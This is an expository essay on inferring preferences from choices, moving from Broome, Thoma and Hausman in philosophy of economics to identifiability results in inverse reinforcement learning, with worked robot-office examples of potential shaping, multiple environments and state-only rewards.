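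The rule gives the answer most people would want for the cake, since it is reasonable to mind being greedy. It also counts Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread as different options when the guests come on Tuesday, but not when the days differ only in name.

Broome used the rule to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If people may distinguish between outcomes however they like, every pattern of choice is coherent. For coherence to rule anything out, we have to forbid some distinctions, which means requiring people to be indifferent between certain outcomes. Rationality then restricts what people may prefer, not just how their preferences fit together, and moderate Humeans deny that it does.

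Someone who wants to infer preferences from behavior can object that Broome's rule depends on norms that can't be inferred from choices. For example, a list of Maurice's holidays doesn't show whether it is rational to mind being a coward. The rule can also hide preferences that people really have. Suppose somebody reliably takes the fruit on the left for no reason. If this preference isn't rational, the rule treats "the apple on the left" and "the apple on the right" as the same option, and an observer who applies it will record inconsistent choices between fruits instead of a simple, predictable preference for the left.

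*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends moderate Humeanism against Broome by arguing that standard decision theory already assumes the description of a decision captures everything relevant to the agent. If so, what the agent cares about would determine which outcomes are different, and no one would need to decide what it is rational to care about. This works for people describing their own decisions, but an observer trying to discover what an agent cares about would already have to know that to tell which outcomes are different.

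Once we distinguish two ways of staying at home, Maurice's choices also can't reveal which one he prefers, if either. He can never choose between them, because one requires that the alternative was Rome and the other that it was the mountains.

### Are preferences anything more than choices?

Many economists would say that he has no such preference. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, are the best-known recent defenders of the view that preferences in economics only summarize choices. On this view, findings about the brain can't refute an economic model, because the model makes no claims about the brain. Econlib (2006) agreed that two fields can't contradict each other if they discuss different things, but objected that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further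 and argues that standard economics contains claims that no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already use other evidence.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a more qualified defense, which depends on how options are described. In the main example of *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), a flatmate sees Thoma drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second morning she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She would have made the same choices even if the drink she chose had been slightly harder to get, so she isn't indifferent. To fit both mornings with one ranking, the flatmate has to describe the options in terms such as "coffee, with no meeting today" and "tea, before a meeting". To cover other mornings, the descriptions must also include the quality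 of the tea and how much milk is left.

Thoma argues that people rarely have attitudes toward options this detailed. Someone who drinks coffee for its taste may never have formed a view about coffee on mornings without meetings. Thoma concludes that if the preferences in economic models are about such detailed options, it is better to treat them as descriptions of what a person does or would choose. This also lets economists apply one theory to deliberate choices, habits and impulses, and to the behavior of rats and pigeons, without knowing what causes any of these.

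This position has trouble accounting for agents' beliefs. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) therefore accepts a "limited mentalism", in which the observer needs to know what agents believe about their options but not what moves them to choose. The description of an option should agree with the agent's beliefs about it and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change what the agent chooses.

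The second condition comes close to establishing when two options are the same, and an observer can try to apply it by experiment. The observer could offer the drinks with and without a meeting and, if the choice changes, include the meeting in the description of the options. But the experiment works only if nothing else that matters has changed between the two mornings, so the observer has to assume that some differences are irrelevant to learn that others matter. Beck objects that, on the ordinary account, a feature changes someone's choice because their preferences respond to it, so Thoma's condition would use information about preferences under another name. It would then pick out the same features as an older proposal to distinguish options wherever the agent's preferences do.

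Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, rejects defining preferences by choices. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) defines a preference as a mental ranking of alternatives that takes in everything the person considers relevant, and that leads to a choice only when combined with beliefs. For example, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. We could follow Thoma and say that they chose different options, since Tony's was "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is closed". Hausman replies that we then couldn't tell which option either of them chose just by watching them walk in.

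Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A player in a game cares which move the opponent makes. A voter doesn't choose who wins the election, but a preference about who wins explains the vote. Past votes help predict a vote between two new candidates only if they are evidence of what the voter thinks about policies and personalities. Thoma can answer that preferences include hypothetical choices. For Hausman, though, a hypothetical choice is a prediction of what someone would do if they believed certain options were available, and a present disposition to choose that way is already a mental preference.

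Some people prefer bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. Hausman agrees that if preferences must stay the same in every context, they have to compare complete states of the world. But he treats this as an idealization, and thinks a rough description is good enough as long as the differences it leaves out don't affect the choices at hand. Describing options by a person's choices distinguishes them no more finely than describing them by what the person wants. Thoma's flatmate sees only coffee one day and tea the next, and the flatmate's list will fail again when Thoma has a sore throat.

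This is a sensible working rule, but it depends on knowing which differences will matter next time. In Beck's example, the flatmate has watched only on mornings without meetings. "She always prefers coffee" and "she prefers coffee except before meetings" summarize that record equally well, but as claims about what produces her choices, they imply different choices on the first morning with a meeting. To decide between them, the flatmate could ask her or use common knowledge about caffeine and nerves, and Hausman's view allows both as evidence about preferences.

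Hausman restricts his account to creatures with the mental capacities it requires. He accepts Francesco Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can also have preferences, in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, but adds that these preferences will have different causes from human ones. The flatmate guessed at the meeting, and Sen's host recognizes good manners, by using what people know about one another's reasons. Because the causes differ, that knowledge may be a poor guide to which options are the same for a committee, an animal or a robot.

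## How much does behavior reveal about rewards on states and actions?

Suppose an observer has settled which situations and actions count as the same, so the lists of states and actions are fixed. The observer also knows the dynamics, but still has to infer the reward function from the robot's behavior, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

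We can already predict what the robot will do in the same office from a record of its policy. We look for a reward function so that we can predict what it will do in a different office. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. People change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a forecaster who knows only the old rules will make wrong predictions.

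Even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function fits every set of purchases. Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. If the robot always takes one particular action in each state, its policy also fits any reward that is positive for that action and 0 for the others, and the positive number can differ from state to state. This is Shah's $U$ with arbitrary positive values for the chosen actions. Ng and Russell's method picks the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but this gives little reason to think the reward is the robot's own.

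### What a noisy robot reveals

A perfect optimizer sweeps whether a clean floor is worth slightly more to it than a dirty one or a thousand times more. A robot that sometimes takes the worse action, and does so less often the more it would lose, reveals how much is at stake. Cao and colleagues therefore study an agent that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( f(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H(s_t) \Big), \qquad H(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

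Here $f$ is the reward. The entropy $H$ is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely, so the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If $V(s)$ is the best total the agent can expect from state $s$, its optimal policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

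Every action has some chance of occurring, and better actions are more likely. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes a perfect optimizer.

Suppose the observer has watched for so long that they know $\pi$ exactly, and that they also know $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any function $v$ on states, and exactly one reward function will then make $\pi$ the optimal policy and $v$ the agent's value function:

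$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] + v(s).$$

The first term depends on how often the robot takes the action, and is very negative for rare actions. The second removes the part of an action's appeal that comes from the state it leads to, since the robot would accept a poor immediate reward to reach a valuable state. The third is the same for every action in state $s$, so it doesn't affect which action the robot chooses there. It adjusts the rewards so that being in $s$ is worth exactly $v(s)$.

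The formula is the policy equation solved for $f$. Most of the proof shows that the resulting agent's value function is $v$, which follows because $\gamma$ is less than 1.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in all. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. Watching for longer doesn't reduce this number, because the observer already knows the policy exactly.

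### Three rewards for one policy

In the office with two rooms, L and R, the robot can stay or switch at each step. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose that in either room the robot has a 0.8 probability of choosing the action that leads to L. There are four rewards to find, and $v(L)$ and $v(R)$ can be chosen freely. The table shows three choices.

| Step | $v(L)=v(R)=0$ | $v(L)=\log 400,\ v(R)=\log 25$ | $v(L)=0,\ v(R)=4$ |
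|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | −0.22 | 2.77 | −0.22 |
| Go from L to R | −1.61 | 2.77 | −3.61 |
| Go from R to L | −0.22 | 0 | 3.78 |
| Stay in R | −1.61 | 0 | 0.39 |

In the first column the rewards are $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.2$. Both rooms are worth zero to the robot, so it doesn't matter to the robot where its next step begins, and it appears to care only about its actions. In the second column the robot gets a reward of $\log 16$, or about 2.77, for every step that begins in L, whatever it does next, so it cares only about where it is. The robot in the third column is better off in R, where every reward is higher than any reward in L. It still tends to go to L because, from the same starting room, the reward for a step that ends in R is 3.39 lower than for one that ends in L.

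All three robots go to L 80% of the time. But if we make them more patient by raising $\gamma$ to 0.9, without changing their rewards, they go to L 80%, 92% and 45% of the time, respectively.

Setting $v = 0$ works for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, since the reward is then $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward is the noisy counterpart of Shah's $U$ and is vacuous for the same reason. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the agent as if it considered only the current step.

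### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

The differences between the columns have a name from older work. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described *potential shaping*, which adds a term to the reward for each transition:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The function $\Phi$, called the potential, can assign any number to each state. The robot gives up $\Phi(s)$ when it leaves state $s$ and receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for the next state, $s'$. Over a whole run, the discounted amounts cancel except for the first, so the discounted total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The robot can't change where it started, so shaping never affects which policy is better. Setting $\Phi(L) = 0$ and $\Phi(R) = -4$ turns the first column of the table into the third.

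If rewards depend only on the state and action, two rewards produce the same noisy policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to infinite sets of states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events that have zero probability.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the result depends on the entropy bonus. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus, it takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the difference of 2 from the odds. If a penalty on squared probabilities replaces the bonus, the agent always takes the better action, and the observer can tell only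 that the difference is at least 1. Even with the entropy bonus, an observer can be misled by a constraint it doesn't know about. If the agent can't take the better action more than 75% of the time, the observer will infer a difference of only $\log 3$, about 1.1.

A second ambiguity appears when the reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose the floor is dirty, the robot can sweep or wait, and the run ends after one step. Waiting gives zero reward, and sweeping cleans the floor four times out of five.

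| What the robot likes | Sweeps, floor clean | Sweeps, floor still dirty | Expected reward for sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sweeping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failed sweeps | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |

Each robot has to choose before it knows whether the sweep will work, so only the expected reward affects its choice. The three robots therefore sweep equally often, although the first has a preference about the floor and the second has one about its own action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution* in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). It can alter $R(s,a,s')$ in any way that leaves $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') \mid s,a]$ the same for every state and action, so transitions that can't happen can be given any reward.

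So the first column of the two-room table can be read in two ways. The robot might earn its reward for choosing the move toward L or for ending the step in L. If every move in the office succeeds, the two rewards differ only on transitions that cannot happen.

In the original office, it doesn't matter which reward the observer picks, as long as it fits the behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all the rewards that fit a noisy policy rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

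If the robot gets a better brush that works nine times out of ten, the expected reward for sweeping becomes 0.9 for the robot that likes clean floors, stays at 0.8 for the one that likes sweeping, and falls to 0.4 for the one that likes failure. A robot that earns −2 for a clean floor and 12 for a failed sweep also had an expected reward of 0.8 with the old brush. With the new one it expects −0.6, so it would rather wait. By choosing the rewards for a clean floor and a failed sweep, we can give the new expected reward any value and still fit the old behavior equally well.

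Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the dynamics change, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the old behavior have different optimal policies in the new environment. Some of the rewards that fit are at distance 1 from each other, the greatest possible distance between two rewards. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, unless the robot's actions never affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and an observer with sensible expectations about robots would think it unlikely that a robot loves failed sweeps. But those expectations come from the observer, not from the behavior, and they don't help much in deciding between "likes a clean floor" and "likes sweeping".

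### Choices between outcomes

A robot that chooses between sweeping and waiting never gets to choose between a sweep that works and one that fails. If it could, the robot that likes clean floors would usually pick the success, the robot that likes failure would usually pick the failure, and the robot that likes sweeping would pick each half the time. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much different kinds of data reveal, assuming an unlimited supply of each:

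| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy policy | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete runs | the same, and the scale of the reward |
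| Noisy choices between fragments of runs | rewards for impossible transitions |

In the noisy choices, a chooser compares two pieces of behavior with discounted total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$, and picks the second with odds $e^{\beta(G_2 - G_1)}$, where $\beta$ is known. Fragments reveal so much because they can be as short as a single transition, with total $R(s,a,s')$, or even empty, with total 0. The odds between these two give the reward for that transition. Choices between complete runs from the same starting state can't determine it, because shaping changes all their totals by the same amount and so leaves the odds unchanged.

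Exact rankings of fragments reveal less than noisy choices between them. If the chooser never makes a mistake, the observer learns which of two fragments is better but not by how much, and doubling all rewards would leave the choices unchanged. Noisy choices also reveal the size of the difference, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, which may not be true of human choices.

Most existing methods that use such comparisons learn what people want by asking them to judge clips of behavior. An observer trying to learn what a robot wants can get comparisons only if someone can offer the robot a choice between outcomes or ask it about them. Otherwise, the observer has only a log of what the robot did.

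### Bus engines and fixed actions

Econometricians have worked with such logs for decades. In 1987 John Rust used a *dynamic discrete choice* model to describe how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. In such a model, every action at each step has a payoff $f(s,a)$ plus a shock $\epsilon_a$ that the person knows and the economist doesn't. The person always takes whichever action is best overall and never randomizes. A shock might reflect an odd noise that a mechanic noticed in one engine that morning. The economist treats the shocks as independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

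Kang proves that this is the same model as IRL with an entropy bonus. When the shocks have mean zero and the standard scale, and $\lambda = 1$, both models give the same equations for the values and choice probabilities. They therefore predict the same records of states and actions, and no amount of such data can show whether a robot randomizes or always has a reason the observer can't see. In Thoma's coffee and tea case, the morning meeting would be part of the shock.

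The equivalence doesn't determine how to interpret the inferred numbers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward and the shocks mean different things in each. If the list of states omits something that matters, the inferred reward may also reflect the agent's beliefs or the constraints on its actions.

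Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that these models have the same one unknown per state, and that we can remove it by fixing the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. For that action, $a_0$, the formula for $f$ becomes

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a_0] - \lambda \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

This gives one equation for each unknown, and the equations have exactly one solution. The other rewards then follow from the formula.

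In the two-room office, suppose we fix the reward for staying at zero. Then $V(L) = 0.5\,V(L) - \log 0.8$, so $V(L)$ is about 0.45, and similarly $V(R)$ is about 3.22. The robot then earns 2.77 for leaving R and loses 2.77 for leaving L. If we instead fix the reward for switching at zero, the robot earns 0.92 for staying in L and loses 0.92 for staying in R. Both sets of rewards reproduce the 80% exactly. But if we raise $\gamma$ to 0.9, the robot would go to L 57% of the time under the first set and 85% under the second.

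Kang describes the fixed action as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That seems right only for the setting that produced the data. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) calls the assumption "not innocuous" because it can affect predictions about changed conditions. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki found that the assumption doesn't distort these predictions when the change adds a known amount to the payoffs. A known subsidy, for example, doesn't change the dynamics or the discount factor, so the shaping terms still cancel. With other changes, the error can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

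Fixing one action's reward makes most sense when someone knows its payoff from another source. In the bus example, that action is replacing the engine, and a new engine has a price, but there is no such price for a robot's waiting. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a wider family of such assumptions, which fix some average of the rewards in each state. One makes the rewards in each state add up to zero, and another uses observed rewards for a sample of actions. Using observed rewards is better because it adds information about the agent.

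### A second environment

Behavior under other conditions can also supply the missing numbers. Suppose the observer sees two robots that have the same reward $f(s,a)$ and the same $\lambda$, but different discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or different dynamics, $T$ and $\tilde T$. A change to the reward is invisible in the first robot's behavior only if it has the form $w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T[w(s') \mid s,a]$ for some function $w$. To be invisible in the second robot's behavior as well, it must also have the corresponding form for some $\tilde w$. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if

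$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde T}[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

implies that $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Their second theorem states that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, if any reward fits both. Behavior can't determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

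The two-room office meets this condition if the robots differ only in their discount factors. Let $\Delta = v(L) - v(R)$ for the robot with $\gamma = 0.5$. For a second robot with the same reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the log odds of going to L are $\log 4 + 0.4\Delta$. If the second robot goes to L 92% of the time, $\Delta$ is about 2.77, which gives the second column of the earlier table. If it goes there 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is zero, which gives the first column.

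Changing the dynamics can work too. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 again, but the door between the rooms jams on half of the robot's attempts to switch. The table shows how often the robot chooses the action that keeps it in L or might take it there.

| What the robot earns | Original office | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Jamming door |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log 4$ more for choosing the action toward L | 80% | 80% | 80% |
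| $\log 4$ more for ending a step in L | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| $\log 16$ for starting a step in L | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The first two rows differ only by S′-redistribution, so a different discount factor doesn't separate them. The jamming door does, because the robot no longer always ends up where it tried to go. The door can't separate the last two rows, because with $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of $\log 4$ on arrival is worth the same as a reward of $\log 16$ at the start of the next step.

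The theorem assumes that $f(s,a)$ is the same in both offices, and the second row shows how this can fail. If the robot earns its reward for where it ends up, its expected reward for trying to switch changes when the door starts to jam. An observer who still assumes that $f(s,a)$ is the same would infer the third row. That happens to predict the same behavior whatever the door does, but its predictions would be wrong if the discount factor changed.

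*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run for whether two environments are value-distinguishing, which is hard to tell by inspection. For each action $a$, the matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ describe the dynamics of the two environments. The test stacks the blocks $(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a,\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)$ for all actions on top of each other. Two robots are enough exactly when the stack has rank $2n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-square grid, in which the agent's moves went astray at different rates, also passed.

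Cao and colleagues note that even when the test is passed, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward if the equations come close to having another solution. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when a single environment doesn't exercise everything the reward depends on, some ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback, so more data from that environment can't replace data from a second one.

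Some goals can't be identified from behavior in any number of environments of a given kind. Suppose a timer controls the office lights. A robot that prefers bright rooms can't affect the timer, so it acts exactly like a robot that doesn't care about light. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that changes on its own, as the timer does, the reward can't be identified up to a constant from any number of robots. This is true even if the timer follows a different schedule in each office.

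The observer may still be able to predict what the robot will do without identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid with 400 states in which wind pushed the agent around. Watching agents under four different wind patterns didn't identify the reward, and watching more agents gave no further information, but every reward consistent with the four agents' behavior gave the right policy for other wind patterns. They also studied a 400-state model of a firm that invests under changing productivity. Observing two firms gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but this was enough to predict the behavior of a third firm facing much larger shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, observing the two firms was enough to determine the weights exactly.

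Predicting behavior in one new environment is a modest aim. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that to predict behavior under every small change in the dynamics and any limits on what the agent may do, the observer must know the reward up to a constant. The robot's preference for bright rooms doesn't affect its behavior while the timer controls the lights, but it will once the robot has access to the switch.

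## What is gained by letting only world states matter?

An observer with only one office to watch can still determine the reward up to a constant by assuming more about it. The most common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, so that $f(s,a)$ becomes $f(s)$. The best argument for this is that goals are usually about effects on the world. Someone who wants a clean room will sweep it, vacuum it or pay a cleaner, depending on what is available, while someone who likes sweeping will only sweep. If the robot's goal is a clean room, a reward on states should still predict its behavior after someone replaces the broom with a vacuum.

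### Exchanging the buttons

In the two-room office, let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ again, and suppose the robot moves by pressing buttons. From either room, the left button takes it to L and the right button takes it to R. It presses the left button 80% of the time. A reward on states has to be the same for both buttons, so in each room $s$ the formula for $f$ must give

$$\log 0.8 - 0.5\,v(L) + v(s) = \log 0.2 - 0.5\,v(R) + v(s),$$

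and therefore $v(L) - v(R) = \log 4 / 0.5$, or about 2.77. The reward is also 2.77 higher in L than in R, as in the second column of the earlier table, and only a constant remains open.

Now suppose an electrician exchanges the wires, so that the left button leads to R and the right button to L. Once the robot has adapted, the three rewards from that table give very different predictions:

| What the reward depends on | Presses the left button | Goes to L |
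|---|---|---|
| the button only | 80% | 20% |
| the room only | 20% | 80% |
| both, with R the better room | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The robot that cares about buttons presses the same ones as before, and the robot that cares about rooms goes to the same room as before. The robot in the last row went to L only because pressing the left button gave it so much reward, and now that button takes it to R, the room it prefers. All three rewards fit the original record perfectly, so the prediction in the middle row comes from the assumption that only rooms matter.

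### Disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the agent's true reward under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues prove two theorems for agents whose true reward depends only on the state:

- Suppose the dynamics link all the states. If a reward on states gives the right policy in one environment, it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.
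- Any reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics depends only on the state.

Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. L and R are linked because the robot can reach both from L.

The proof that a state reward carries over is short. Two rewards that give the same policy differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. If both depend only on the state, this difference can't depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If each action has only one possible outcome, all the states the agent can reach from $s$ in one step must then have the same potential. The links between states extend this equality to every state, so $\Phi$ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

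The claim that only state rewards are disentangled is too strong if the reward can also depend on the next state. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, so a state reward with shaping added is disentangled too. But the claim does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If someone disconnects the buttons so that both lead to the same room, a robot that cares only about rooms will press them equally often, while a robot that likes the left button will still prefer it.

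To infer such rewards in practice, Fu and colleagues train a classifier to tell the agent's steps from those of an imitator, while the imitator learns to fool the classifier. Part of the classifier's score for each step is

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is supposed to end up as the reward and $h$ is supposed to absorb any shaping. They tried this on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The inferred state reward matched the true one and still gave the best policy after they changed the dynamics. When they let $g$ depend on the action as well, the resulting policy did only slightly better than random after the change.

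They also inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. When trained on the inferred state reward, the altered ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 when using a policy that imitated the intact ant.

The restriction can also hurt performance. On Half-Cheetah, another running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840 when nothing changed between training and testing. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the method with a different learning algorithm and found that it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

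### Random outcomes and unvisited states

The proof above depends on each action having only one possible outcome. Suppose an office has left, middle and right rooms, and the robot has two buttons. One always takes it to the middle room, and the other takes it to the left or right room with equal probability. The robot can reach all three rooms in one step, so they are all linked. But a robot that earns 1 in the left room, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right behaves exactly like one that doesn't care where it is, because for each robot both buttons have the same expected reward.

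Cao and colleagues therefore criticize Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what the agent's choice of actions has to be like. An agent that has only one available action can satisfy the linking condition, although watching it reveals nothing. Cao and colleagues show that if some state reward fits the policy, it is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only functions $v$ that satisfy

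$$\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a_0] \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

are constant, where $a_0$ is any fixed action. In the three-room office, $v = (1, 0, -1)$ also satisfies these equations. If every action has a certain outcome, linking all the states is necessary and sufficient. The same is true if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. A third button that leads to the left room more often than to the right would be enough here.

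Kang lists other conditions that must hold. If the states fall into groups with no links between them, the potential can take a different constant value in each group. Suppose the state records whether it is day or night. Day always leads to night and night to day, so no state can lead directly to both, and the two are not linked. The observer then can't tell whether the robot prefers day to night. Poor coverage causes a similar problem. If the storeroom is always locked, the observer can't learn how much the robot values it.

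Kang also requires the imitator to match the agent exactly. Otherwise, the classifier's score partly reflects how far the imitator's training has progressed. Even with a perfect match, the score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer could have estimated by counting how often the agent takes each action. The method provides no extra information about the agent, so separating the reward from the shaping depends entirely on the other assumptions.

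When the record is finite, the observer can also mistake chance for a strong preference. Suppose the buttons in the two-room office are nearly broken, so that the left one leads to L 51% of the time and the right one 49%. The linking condition and the condition of Cao and colleagues both still hold. If the robot presses the left button 51% of the time, the observer will infer a preference for L strong enough to predict that a robot with working buttons goes to L 88% of the time. But in a record of 2,500 presses, a robot with no preference would often differ from 50% by one percentage point by chance.

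The rank test for pairs of environments has the same weakness. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that passing it doesn't guarantee correct predictions in other environments when the observer has only demonstrations, not the exact policy. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with angles that measure how much two environments differ.

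An observer who can vary the environment has less need for the state-only assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) allows the reward to depend on actions, as long as it is a weighted sum of known features. The method goes through all the available environments once, then repeatedly picks the one in which the agent's behavior should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

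### When no state reward fits

With any fully known policy, an observer can find a reward on states and actions that fits. For rewards on states this isn't true, so the hypothesis that only states matter can be wrong in a way that the observer can detect. Cao and colleagues prove that a state reward fits a noisy policy if and only if there are values $v$ such that

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a_0]\Big) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

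In the two-room office, this means the robot must press the left button equally often in both rooms. A robot that stays where it is 80% of the time doesn't meet this condition. Under perfect optimization, an observer could explain a robot that always stayed put as indifferent between the rooms. That explanation doesn't work here, because an indifferent robot would stay only half the time. With ten rooms and a button for each, a policy contains 90 independent numbers, and a state reward has only 9 to account for them.

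A robot can pass the test without caring about rooms. One that simply likes the left button also presses it equally often in both rooms, and the observer will conclude that it wants to be in L. Similarly, an observer who assumes that reward depends only on states will mistake a robot that likes sweeping for one that wants a clean floor.

Suppose instead that the robot goes to L 80% of the time from L, but only 60% of the time from R. No state reward fits this behavior exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $v$ that comes closest to solving the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. Here that gives $v(L) - v(R) \approx 1.79$. The resulting reward is 1.59 higher in L than in R, with a penalty of 0.49 for changing rooms, so the robot appears to like L and to dislike moving. An observer who considered only state rewards would have missed the dislike of moving.

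Some methods hide this kind of failure. Ni and colleagues infer a state reward by matching how often the agent visits each state, without using its actions. With Fu and colleagues' theorem, they prove that the inferred reward equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state. But visit counts leave out the order of the visits. If a robot starts equally often in each of two rooms and stays put 80% of the time, it spends half its time in each. The counts don't show its habit of staying put, and a reward that is the same in both rooms reproduces them exactly.

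### Who decides what a state is?

The observer also chooses the list of states, and this choice can change the result of the test. Suppose the state records the robot's previous and current rooms. The robot that usually stays put now passes, because a state reward can favor states in which the two rooms are the same. But a reward on pairs of successive rooms is a reward on moves, given one step late. From L the next pair is always LL or LR, and from R it is always RL or RR. No link joins these two groups, so the ambiguity that the state-only assumption was supposed to remove returns.

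Keeping track of history also increases the number of states. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) consider an animal that gets food only if it visits several places in order, with a time limit between visits. To describe this with ordinary states, we need a variable for each place that records whether the animal has been there, and a timer for each interval. With ten places, the visit variables alone multiply the number of states by 1,024.

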